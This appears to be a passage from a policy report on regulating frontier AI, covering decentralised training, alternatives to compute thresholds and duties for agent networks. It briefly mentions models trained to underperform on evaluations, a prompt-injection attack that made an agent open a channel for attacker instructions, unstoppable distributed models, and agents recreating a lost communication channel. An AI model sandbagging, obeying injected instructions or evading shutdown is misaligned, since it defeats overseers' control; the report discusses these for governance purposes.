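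Some developers want to build models that nobody can extract in full. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposes models that stay permanently divided among many owners. Contributors would earn transferable credentials for using the model, and extracting a complete copy would take more compute than training a new one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) extends the idea to training and running a model without anyone ever assembling the complete weights. Long identifies the main danger as the "No-Off Problem", in which no single party can halt a model that a network has trained together.

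Long, who works at Pluralis, nevertheless argues that such networks are safer than today's companies because they are transparent and share power among many people. The argument has some merit, since every request has to pass through the network, which could therefore enforce rules on all its users. That is impossible once people have downloaded an open-weight model. But the owners would choose those rules and could change them, and they earn money when people use the model. The open-source exemption also seems unlikely to apply, because it is meant for models with public parameters and nobody could get the parameters of these models.

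### Running a model on many owners' machines

Running a trained model takes much less coordination than training one. In the simplest arrangement, many owners each host a full copy of an open-weight model, and software sends each request to a free machine. If a model is too big for one machine, several owners can each host some of its layers.

Splitting a model across machines makes it slow, because a language model normally writes one token at a time and each token has to pass through every machine. If a model is spread over ten machines and each hop takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes at least half a second and a 1,000-token answer takes more than eight minutes. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, reduced this delay by producing a whole sequence on each pass. They tested the design on three machines connected over the public internet, at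 sizes of up to 75.8 billion parameters. The experiment was about serving a model of that size and is not evidence that the model would perform well.

Compute thresholds don't count inference, whether or not it is decentralised. A model that runs across a thousand strangers' computers keeps the legal status it got from its training, and its developer can't monitor it for misuse any better than any other downloaded copy. The hosts haven't changed the weights, so they don't become providers of the model. The open-source exemption concerns the developer and doesn't affect the hosts.

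A company that sells access to the network through a website under its own name would still count as the provider of an AI system, and its duties would depend on the uses it intends. Without such a company, users' programs would connect directly to the hosts, and no one would clearly be the provider. A regulator could order individual hosts to stop, but the service would continue as long as enough other hosts held the same layers.

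Agent networks widen this gap. In the five-model example, a regulator can still identify the sixth company even if all five models run on strangers' machines. But if there is no sixth company and nobody operates the agents' models as a whole, a regulator who traces an agent to its model may find a developer that published the weights long ago and hosts who each saw a fragment of the work.

### Can the rules keep ahead?

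The main reply to these worries is that decentralised training lags far behind ordinary training. Covenant-72B used less than a twentieth of the EU compute threshold, and Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest ordinary ones. A criminal group that wants a strong model could also more easily download Llama 3.1-405B, which is available to anyone and took nearly 80 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B.

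Growth in decentralised training could weaken this reply. Since 2020, the compute used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year, against about fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that if both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. They would reach the EU threshold sooner because it doesn't rise with the frontier. If compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, a decentralised run would pass the EU's 10^25 in spring 2027 and California's 10^26 around the start of 2028.

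The trend looks unlikely to hold that well. It began with tiny experiments, whose size is easy to multiply. Covenant-72B was within the range of sizes Epoch AI had already given for 2025, and no larger run seems to have been completed after it by December 2026.

The supply of willing contributors is the main limit on decentralised training. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4×10^18 operations per second at its peak, enough for a training run of about 2×10^25 operations in 100 days. That would pass the EU threshold, but it took the largest volunteer computing effort in history. Networks that pay contributors could grow much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that the equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a run of 3×10^27 operations. Bitcoin miners' machines can't train models, so the comparison shows only how much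 money such a network can attract. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

Better hardware controls might eventually reach distributed training runs. Rahman recommends a registry of AI chips, combined with chips that can prove their location. Distributed training is less efficient than ordinary training and needs more chips, so a registry would catch it more easily. Rahman also wants registration rules to count a cluster's memory as well as its speed, which would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 run by roughly half. Network-level measures look much weaker. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would have very little effect, and capping everyone's connection speed would be an extreme burden on people who have nothing to do with AI.

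Chips with these functions are years away. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip counters a regulator could trust would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. Even if chip companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari wrote, the counters would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest. Older chips would still lack the functions. So if decentralised training keeps growing at its historical rate, it will pass the EU's threshold more than four years before the hardware controls are ready, and reach the frontier at about the time they arrive.

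Regulators could use ordinary methods much sooner. Rahman recommends short-notice inspections, checks on large chip purchases, and rewards for whistleblowers, because a developer with hundreds of secret sites must employ many people who could report it. These methods would work quite well against a private company hiding a run, but less well against a government. They would add little for networks like Bittensor, which publish what they are doing. The EU could say now, while these networks' runs are small and their organisers can still be identified, that whoever organises a run or publishes its result counts as the provider.

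## What could trigger duties instead of training compute?

Even a regulator who could count every operation in every training run would still have to decide whether the total is a good guide to danger. Evidence since 2025 has mostly favoured the critics of compute thresholds, but the alternatives also have faults. Of the five discussed here, only a test of the whole system would catch the five-model example on the basis of its capabilities, and someone would first have to pick that system out from thousands of others.

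### Is compute still a good filter?

Defenders of compute thresholds give them a fairly limited role. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three thresholds that a law might set. A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is acceptable. A capability threshold specifies what a model must be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. A compute threshold only identifies models for closer scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security. It should not decide anything important by itself, because capability is already an imperfect guide to risk and compute is a less direct one. Heim and Koessler defend the same limited role, after considering other measures such as "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for improvements in algorithms.

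The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks even this is too generous. Ansari quotes her describing the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and saying that fixed thresholds are likely to fail.

If models trained with the same compute vary in how dangerous they are, lawmakers can set the threshold low and accept some false alarms, each of which requires an evaluation. But if the relationship between compute and danger changes over time, a threshold that worked well one year misses dangerous models the next. For example, if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1×10^25 in two years and 1.2×10^24 in four. Erben and colleagues' defence of the EU threshold, which Ansari summarises, includes a method for updating it. Lawmakers can lower the threshold as the compute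 needed for an ability falls, but more and more developers will be able to afford a training run that reaches it.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training compute threshold works only if training advanced models requires large clusters that somebody monitors, and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Decentralised training threatens that monitoring, and several recent findings bear on whether models below the threshold will stay harmless.

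*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in how well they predict text after pre-training. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training, especially the shift to models that reason step by step. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period and tested the models on a small amount of text. The inference is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning.

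This evidence counts against using pre-training compute as a measure, but less against the EU and California thresholds, which also count later training. Better evidence against those thresholds comes from Kaplan, who disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations in total. California's threshold therefore already misses models that lawmakers presumably wanted to cover. The EU's threshold of 10^25 still works as a filter for the strongest single models, provided the Commission keeps lowering it.

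Neither threshold could catch the five-model example. The table sets out five other triggers.

| Trigger | Who measures it | When the result is available | Does it catch the five-model example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of each model | The developer or an outside evaluator | After training | Only if one of the models is dangerous alone |
| Capability of the whole system | The company that assembles it, or an evaluator | After assembly, and again after each change | Yes, if somebody requires the test |
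| Size or spending of the company | Accountants | Every year, before any training run | Only if the companies are large |
| Inference compute | Cloud companies and the system's operator | While the system runs | Only on expensive tasks |
| Autonomy and tool access | The provider, from the design | Before release, until a customer adds tools | Only if the orchestrator acts on its own |

### Tests of each model

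Leading developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, each of which ties stronger security and controls to what a model can do.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer might measure one such ability. Evaluators ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, give only some of them access to the model, and calculate the difference between the two groups' success rates. If 5 per cent succeed without the model and 20 per cent with it, the model has added 15 percentage points. This measures the danger much more directly than training compute does, but it is slow and needs many volunteers, and legislators would have to decide how large an increase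 should trigger duties.

Ordinary benchmarks cost less to run, but they become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI reports scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU of 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4 for GPT-4 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93. A law that set its trigger at 85 per cent in 2022 would soon have covered nearly every serious model, and no score on that test could now separate the strongest models from the merely good ones.

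Lawmakers can avoid a fixed score by comparing models with one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The EU's "high-impact capabilities" likewise depend on the most advanced models of the day. But a model drops out of a relative definition once others overtake it, even though it can help with an attack as much as before. Dropping it is reasonable only if defences have improved.

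A developer that wants to stay under a capability trigger can give its model too few tokens or withhold tools during testing, or train it to do badly on the tests. An evaluator can counter this with extra training meant to bring out hidden abilities, but that requires access to the weights. The timing of the tests is harder to fix, because by the time anyone can test the finished model, the developer has paid for training and outsiders may already have had a chance to steal the model.

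The five developers in the running example would probably all pass. Their models are mid-sized, and each developer tests only its own.

### Pretraining loss as a single number

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text after pre-training. This measure seems to avoid the worst problems of both compute and benchmarks.

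If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Its pretraining loss is the average over text it has not seen before, and its perplexity is e raised to that average. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki regards pretraining as learning to compress text, and better compression as the main source of new abilities. Unlike a benchmark score, pretraining loss doesn't reach a ceiling set by faulty questions after a few years, although nobody knows how low it can go.

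Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements", and to cross each limit only when they can monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

That could happen quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to loss figures that OpenAI measured on its own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.90, roughly the loss of GPT-4o, to 0.70 would have taken nine years at the earlier rate but takes about fifteen months at the later one.

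Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own curve, and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most damaging problem is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

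| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores differ less, at 130, 133 and 140.

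Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a lower bound on its capability but no upper bound. A regulator could safely treat a model with a very low loss as capable, but could not assume that a model with a higher loss is harmless. Compute thresholds and capability tests share this weakness.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is gaming. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, explains that a developer could change its training, with almost no effort, so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case. A model trained never to write the letter Z assigns it probability zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but subtler changes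 might not clearly be tricks, such as training a model to predict several tokens together because that works better.

The third is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

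Loss per token is awkward to compare even between two companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.8, the model that reads it as one token has a loss of 1.8 per token and the model that reads it as two has 0.9. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared data set, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the effect of token length.

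The two scientists disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had already named advances outside pre-training as a weakness and had asked for other measurements too. Larsen and colleagues list most of the same faults but still support a limit on loss, because they expect that it would slow development and that companies could amend it later. They worry more that developers would keep finding better algorithms without using them, then advance suddenly when the limit ended.

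The drawbacks also matter less for a law that imposes duties than for a limit that stops development. Requiring GPT-4.5's developer to run an unnecessary evaluation would do much less harm than stopping the model by mistake. Failing to cover o3 would be serious under either kind of rule.

Kaplan would replace training compute with three measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would place outside auditors inside companies to check the results. The capability score has problems too. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on an outside author's website, describes how Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's public index, which uses a statistical method from exam design to estimate test difficulty and model ability together. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and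 its scores are not comparable with the public ones.

A law would have to use the public index, which is imprecise, or require companies to hand over their tests. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about seven points. The scales differ, but on Anthropic's index seven points is about the distance between o1 and o3, which are clearly different models. A company whose model scored just above a legal threshold could reasonably argue that the true score was below it.

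None of these numbers would help with the five-model example. Each of the five models has its own loss and score, and the orchestrator is ordinary software with no pretraining loss.

### Tests of the whole system

A regulator could instead test the finished product, with its models and tools and within a stated budget, and impose duties if the product can do something dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly includes systems in its definition of frontier AI, while the Frontier Model Forum's definition covers only models.

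A system's benchmark scores depend on the effort put into its scaffolding, tools and prompts. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for each of three agent benchmarks covering software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The lower forecast assumes a plain agent, and the higher one assumes developers have improved all three components. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify the effort as well as the score.

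The sixth company could stay under such a threshold without lying. It could set a small default budget and let customers raise it, sell the code interpreter separately, or submit one version of the orchestrator for testing and improve it the following week. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the most capable configuration that a customer can assemble from the company's products, and require the company to repeat the test after important changes.

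The larger difficulty is deciding whom to test. Few developers train large models, but any competent programmer can build an orchestrator. If every firm that combined two models had to run a full evaluation, nearly all the money would go on testing email programs and customer-service tools. If only suspicious systems had to be tested, the regulator would need another trigger to identify them.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems already treat linked systems as one, based on their purpose. The draft classifies systems, not models, and lets a provider exclude high-risk uses. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of how agents behave over many turns, therefore goes too far in reading it as potentially making every general-purpose model high-risk. Because classification depends on purpose, a general assistant that can break into networks may not be high-risk, even though a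 recruitment tool that scores badly on every benchmark is.

In the five-model example, a system test is the only trigger based directly on what the combination can do. It requires a company that controls the combination and can submit it for testing. If agents from different operators find one another online, an evaluator can test any one of them but not the group, which may have different members by the time the test begins.

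### The size or spending of the company

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that frontier AI rules should apply to companies instead of individual models. A company would owe duties based on its size or its spending on AI research, regardless of which models it trained that year.

A company's revenue or spending could trigger company-wide duties. Accountants already measure both, the figures are available before a training run starts, and better algorithms don't make them out of date. The duties would apply to everything the company ran, including models it never sold, such as OpenAI's research model in the July 2026 incident.

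California uses part of this approach, since its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists design choices that California is still making, including which companies such laws should cover.

A company could avoid a spending threshold by describing AI research as product engineering, by receiving computing power from a partner instead of buying it, or by dividing the work with another firm. Rules that combine the accounts of affiliated companies deal with subsidiaries but not with independent partners. A threshold based only on spending could also cover the wrong companies, such as a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on self-driving software and builds nothing that could help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by covering only companies that have also trained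 a model with more than 10^25 operations, so it still depends on training compute.

The rule would probably miss all six companies in the running example. If each developer's final training run cost $30 million and made up a tenth of its annual research spending, the developer would spend $300 million a year on research, well under Anthropic's proposed threshold of $1 billion. The sixth company pays engineers and buys access to models, and buying access is not research.

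If the sixth company were one of the largest technology firms, an entity-based law could cover the orchestrator without anyone having to decide whether it is a model or a system. An entity-based rule is therefore well suited to the large networks that frontier developers run themselves, but poorly suited to a small firm that is good at combining other people's models.

### Inference compute

Using more computation at run time makes agents more capable, so lawmakers could impose duties on anyone who uses more than a set amount to run models. They would have to decide whether to count all the computation an operator uses to run models or only what goes into a single task.

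The total compute used to run a model mostly measures its popularity. A service answering a billion simple questions can use as much compute as a laboratory working on one problem, even though only the laboratory is doing something unusual. Measuring compute per task would track the danger more closely, but an agent's work has no natural boundary between one task and the next. An operator could stop an agent, save its notes and have another agent continue under a different account.

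Cloud companies could supply some of the evidence. Ansari describes proposals that would make them check who their customers are and keep records for regulators, and thinks these requirements could extend from training to inference. Training customers are few and rent chips for weeks, whereas inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many generated by programs. Inspecting these requests raises greater privacy concerns because they contain what people have asked.

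Ansari reviewed twenty possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling inference, and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. The mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates. Users can spread their requests over many false accounts, and a company can misstate which model it is running. None of the twenty is adequate against a state with strong technical resources. The ratings cover commercial services, so they leave out people running open-weight models on their own machines.

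In the five-model example, a threshold measured in operations would be hard to apply. The sixth company knows how many tokens it buys but not how many operations each token takes, because that depends on details developers often keep secret. Each developer knows the operations per token but sees only its own share of the requests. The sixth company could more easily apply a threshold in tokens or dollars, though the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps changing.

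Any such threshold would catch the orchestrator only when a customer paid for a very long run. That covers the case Ansari worries about most, in which heavy inference makes up for modest training. It would miss orchestrators that needed little inference to do something dangerous, and would miss more of them as models became more efficient.

### Autonomy and tool access

A system that can send money, run code or change a database without asking anyone can do harm that a system producing only text cannot. A trigger based on autonomy would list such permissions and count how many steps the system may take before it needs a person's approval.

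Autonomy doesn't by itself make a system high-risk under the AI Act, but it is a factor in other decisions under the Act. Annex XIII includes a model's autonomy and the tools it can access among the criteria for designating it as having systemic risk. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider how autonomously a system acts when deciding whether to add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight areas already on that list. It could add an agent that manages welfare payments without supervision, but an entry for autonomous agents in general would need new legislation.

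A trigger based on connected tools is as easy to apply as a compute threshold. A provider knows which tools it has connected, so it can tell before release whether the rule applies. A regulator could check by reading the software's permissions, without running any tests.

A trigger based on autonomy and tool access is also easy to avoid. A provider can add an approval button that users press without reading, or ship the agent without tools and let customers connect their own, which the Model Context Protocol makes simple. The rule would need to cover tools that a provider makes easy to add, and to depend on whether people actually review what they approve.

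The bigger objection is that autonomy is often a poor measure of danger. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds acts alone and uses a payment tool, but the worst it can do is lose some of its owner's money. A lawmaker would have to limit the trigger to tools that can cause serious harm, such as those that give access to other people's networks or to laboratory equipment. The rule would still cover incompetent agents as well as skilled ones, which is defensible because an incompetent agent with access to a power grid is also dangerous.

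The orchestrator in the five-model example returns an answer to a customer. If the answer is a working program for breaking into a company's network and the customer runs it, an autonomy trigger would not apply, because the orchestrator took no action of its own. If the sixth company let the orchestrator run the program itself, the trigger would apply, regardless of who trained the models or how little they cost.

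Autonomy is also the only one of the five triggers that is much use when nobody is in charge of a network. Each agent has an operator that gave it its tools, so each operator can know whether the duties apply to it without knowing which other agents its agent will meet. The duties would then apply to each agent separately, and an agent without dangerous tools would be exempt even if it could persuade another agent to use dangerous tools.

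### Compute as a screen, tests as the decision

Most researchers who defend compute thresholds, and several who criticise them, favour combining compute with other measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes compute as the initial filter and capability as the main trigger for safety measures. Ansari also accepts compute as a first screen, and notes that Pistillo and colleagues want capability evaluations and monitoring after release to complement it. The EU already has a version of this combination, since developers can contest its compute-based presumption with test results.

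Whether a law requires all of its conditions or any one of them matters as much as the conditions themselves. Anthropic's proposal covers only large companies with a model trained using more than 10^25 operations, which keeps the number of regulated firms small. A law designed to find dangerous systems would instead require a company to evaluate its product if it met any one condition, such as training a large model, letting an agent use dangerous tools without approval, or selling runs above a certain budget. The heavier duties would apply only if the evaluation found a dangerous capability, so a false alarm would lead only to one round of testing.

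This would clearly improve how the rules handle the sixth company. The compute screen would still miss it, but its whole system would be tested if it let the orchestrator run code on other people's networks or sold very large budgets. Lawmakers would have to set the budget threshold high enough to exclude ordinary software firms, and nobody has yet published the measurements needed to choose that threshold.

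Better tests can't catch dangerous systems that the screens miss. Suppose the screens pick out 80 per cent of dangerous systems and the tests recognise 90 per cent of those. Together they find 72 per cent, and even perfect tests would find no more than 80. The screens would tend to miss systems that are cheap to run, built by small firms and designed to hand their results to a person, like the five-model example.

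Some systems would also become dangerous after passing a test. The sixth company might replace one of its five models, or a customer might connect a new tool. A rule can require the company to test again after its own changes, but the company may never learn of its customers' changes. Two products that have each passed can also start working together online. Neither company has changed anything, so neither has a reason to test again, and this would not set off any trigger based on a single company's model, product, spending or permissions.

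## What duties could apply to orchestrators and agent networks?

Researchers and regulators mostly propose five duties for the operator of an orchestrator that has triggered regulation: testing how agents interact before release, keeping logs that let investigators reconstruct a sequence of actions, stopping subtasks that one agent has handed to another, limiting what agents can access, and investigating incidents with the other companies involved. Registration would support all five by showing who is responsible for each agent. The company that runs the orchestrator in the five-model example could do nearly all of this alone. When agents meet on the open internet, no single company runs the whole network, so each duty must either fall to someone else or be limited to what an operator can do with its own agent.

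In a framework written for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues sort agent systems into three tiers by the minimum rules that bind any two agents in them. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept its rules, much as airlines from different countries follow the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization. In open environments, the agents share no rules, and an operator has to assume that any unfamiliar agent may be hostile.

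The first two of this report's three cases belong to the singular tier. One company chooses and runs every agent, so it matters little that five companies trained the models. In the third case, there are several operators and nobody is in charge. Their agents may meet either in a marketplace with an owner and conditions of entry, or somewhere with no such owner.

| Duty | One operator runs every agent | Several operators share a marketplace | Agents meet on the open internet |
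|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interactions | The operator tests the whole system | The marketplace runs joint tests | Each operator tests against simulated strangers |
| Logs | The operator keeps one log | Each operator signs its part and the marketplace joins them | Each operator has only its own side |
| Halting subtasks | The operator stops everything | The marketplace suspends agents, and operators stop their own | Each operator stops its own |
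| Limits on reach | The operator sets them | The operators and the marketplace set them | Each operator limits its own agent |
| Investigation | The operator leads, with help from the models' developers | The participants follow an agreed plan | An authority has to find the operators first |

Reid and colleagues identify who is able to act but make no policy recommendations, so turning their controls into legal duties is a separate step. Nugteren has gone furthest in doing this for the EU, making nine recommendations and naming a lead body for each.

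### Testing agents together

Nugteren wants the European Commission to require interaction tests wherever a provider can foresee that its system will work with other agents. A provider would test how its agent behaves under competitive pressure, when it receives conflicting instructions, and when it must coordinate with systems that pursue other goals, rather than test it with every possible partner.

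She would divide the work according to what each company can see. A model developer would document how its model tends to behave with other agents and state where it has not tested this. The companies that build and use the system would do most of the testing, because they know where the agents will work. In the five-model example, each of the five developers would supply that documentation, and the sixth company would test the combination.

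Nugteren's testing duty covers high-risk systems and GPAI models, so it would miss the orchestrator if the sixth company sold it as a general assistant. Her first recommendation, that the Commission consider adding agents above some level of autonomy to the high-risk list, is meant to help with this. But the Commission can't add systems outside the list's eight areas without new legislation.

Reid and colleagues suggest that operators start testing in a closed environment with few agents and few permitted actions, and enlarge it as their safeguards prove effective. Testers should also introduce faults deliberately, for example by removing one agent, corrupting an intermediate result or delaying a reply, and check whether the rest of the system contains the fault or makes it worse.

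The amount of testing needed rises quickly with the number of agents. Ten kinds of agent form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while a hundred kinds form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Testers also have to run each combination many times, because the same starting point can lead to different results. A marketplace with a hundred kinds of agent can therefore test only a sample of the combinations. Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of rivals and six months later competes with dozens for the same slots.

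### Rebuilding and stopping a chain of actions

A useful log records who assigned each task, which agent received it, what information went with it, what each tool returned and what the receiving agent did next. This is hard to do with free text. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand over work using forms with fixed fields, such as claim number, date and amount. Software can reject incomplete forms, and an investigator can search thousands of forms.

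When several companies are involved, each can sign its part of the log with a cryptographic key. The signature commits the company to its account but doesn't prove that an action took place. A tamper-evident log makes later changes to the record detectable.

Nugteren would make the depth of logging and the storage period proportional to risk. Current storage periods look short for incidents that come to light late. According to Ansari, OpenAI by default keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days, and Google's standard period is 90 days. OpenAI's part in the RubyGems incident became public about four months after the incident. Those storage periods apply to customers' requests, and OpenAI may have kept its own agents' transcripts for longer. But an investigator who examined a customer's agents after four months might find nothing.

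Keeping logs longer puts privacy at greater risk, since an agent that reads someone's email and bank statements records details of that person's life. Operators could reduce this risk by having agents work with placeholders, such as a code in place of a customer's name, while separate software fills in the real values only for recipients entitled to them. The operator could then keep the log for years and delete the key that links codes to people much sooner.

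Stopping a network is harder than stopping a single agent. Suppose an orchestrator gives a task to agent A, which starts agents B and C. If the operator shuts down only the orchestrator, B and C may keep working unsupervised. Reid and colleagues want the stop signal to pass down the chain, so that each agent stops the ones it started. In case a signal gets lost, they would also limit how long each sub-agent can run and how many can run at once. Tomašev and colleagues would also keep track of every process an agent has delegated, and want a safe way to resume the work after a false alarm.

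This duty is realistic for one operator. The sixth company could give each subtask a permit that expires after, say, thirty minutes unless the orchestrator renews it, so B and C would stop even if they never received a signal. Between companies, a stop signal is only a request, so a law would have to require the recipient to comply. The law would also have to cover new channels, since OpenAI's agents replaced their lost message board within days.

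### Limits on what agents may reach

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published detailed guidance on this duty. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely the agent decides what to do, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it.

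A company can confine an agent to a sealed test environment, let it into internal systems, or connect it to outside services, and at each stage it can give the agent read-only access to data. IMDA describes four arrangements for supervision, from a person approving every action to a person only observing. It also notes an advantage of using several agents, because a company can give each one a narrow set of permissions, while a single agent would need them all.

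Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary guidance for companies. MDDI's launch notice, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), described it in January as the first comprehensive guide of its kind, and IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Lawmakers elsewhere could turn much of it into duties, because agents' permissions are easy to write down and check.

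An agent's permissions need checking each time it acts. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Reid and colleagues also recommend that an agent delegating a task pass on only the permissions the task requires. Otherwise an agent without access to a database can get the data by asking an agent that has access.

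Agents can also acquire new connections while they work. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack that tricked an agent into opening a new chat channel, through which the attacker's bot could give it instructions. A list of permitted connections blocks this if the software refuses all others.

Human approval is the most familiar limit and the easiest to overestimate. If a thousand agents each ask for approval once an hour and a reviewer spends two minutes on each request, the operator needs about 33 reviewers working at all times. Reid and colleagues would set a maximum load per reviewer and pause low-priority agents when requests exceed it. They would also insert known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how fast they respond. A law that requires human approval should also require such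 checks.

### Investigating incidents together

When several companies' agents cause harm together, no single company has the records to explain it. Nugteren therefore wants the Commission and the AI Office to say when companies should investigate jointly, the minimum they must share, and who coordinates if the incident crosses borders. In the earlier example of a bank whose scoring agent accepted false figures, the AI Office could bring together the bank's supplier, the model's developer and the company whose agent sent the figures.

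She would also let users, researchers and civil society groups notify the AI Office of suspected incidents. Outsiders brought the RubyGems case to light, which supports her proposal.

Nugteren, who works at Microsoft AI, wants voluntary pilots before binding rules. Pilots make sense for technical standards, which nobody has tried at scale. But companies that expect lawsuits have a reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, so pilots are less suited to the duty to hand over logs after an incident. A legislator could impose that duty now and leave the format of the logs to pilots.

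### What would a register contain?

Investigators can bring companies together only if they know whose agents took part. Nugteren therefore wants agents to carry verifiable identifiers. She takes the main technical elements from *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. These elements are secure digital identities, a unique identifier for each running instance and activity logs that an auditor can check. Outside bodies could also certify an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use and how it handles data.

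"Registering agents" can mean four different things:

| What the register lists | What it tells an investigator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent type, such as version 3 of a recruiting agent | What the product can do and which tests it passed | Thousands of copies share one entry, and each update changes it |
| Running instance | Which copy took an action | Instances may exist for minutes and number in the millions |
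| Operator | Which person or company to contact | It doesn't show which of the operator's agents acted |
| Network | Which agents work together, and for whom | Membership changes constantly, and an open network has nobody to register it |

The most practical design registers operators and lets them issue identifiers to their own agents. An authority verifies each operator's identity and registers its public key. The operator signs an identifier for each agent with the matching private key, and anyone who deals with the agent can check the signature against the register. The register stays small however many agents an operator starts, and the identifiers appear in the logs. Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to have this link to a verified legal owner before entering a market, including agents created by other agents.

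In the five-model example, the sixth company would register as the operator and list the orchestrator as a product, along with the models it uses. Registering the network separately would add little, because the company is already responsible for the whole network. A register of networks on the open internet is impossible because no single company is responsible for a whole network there.

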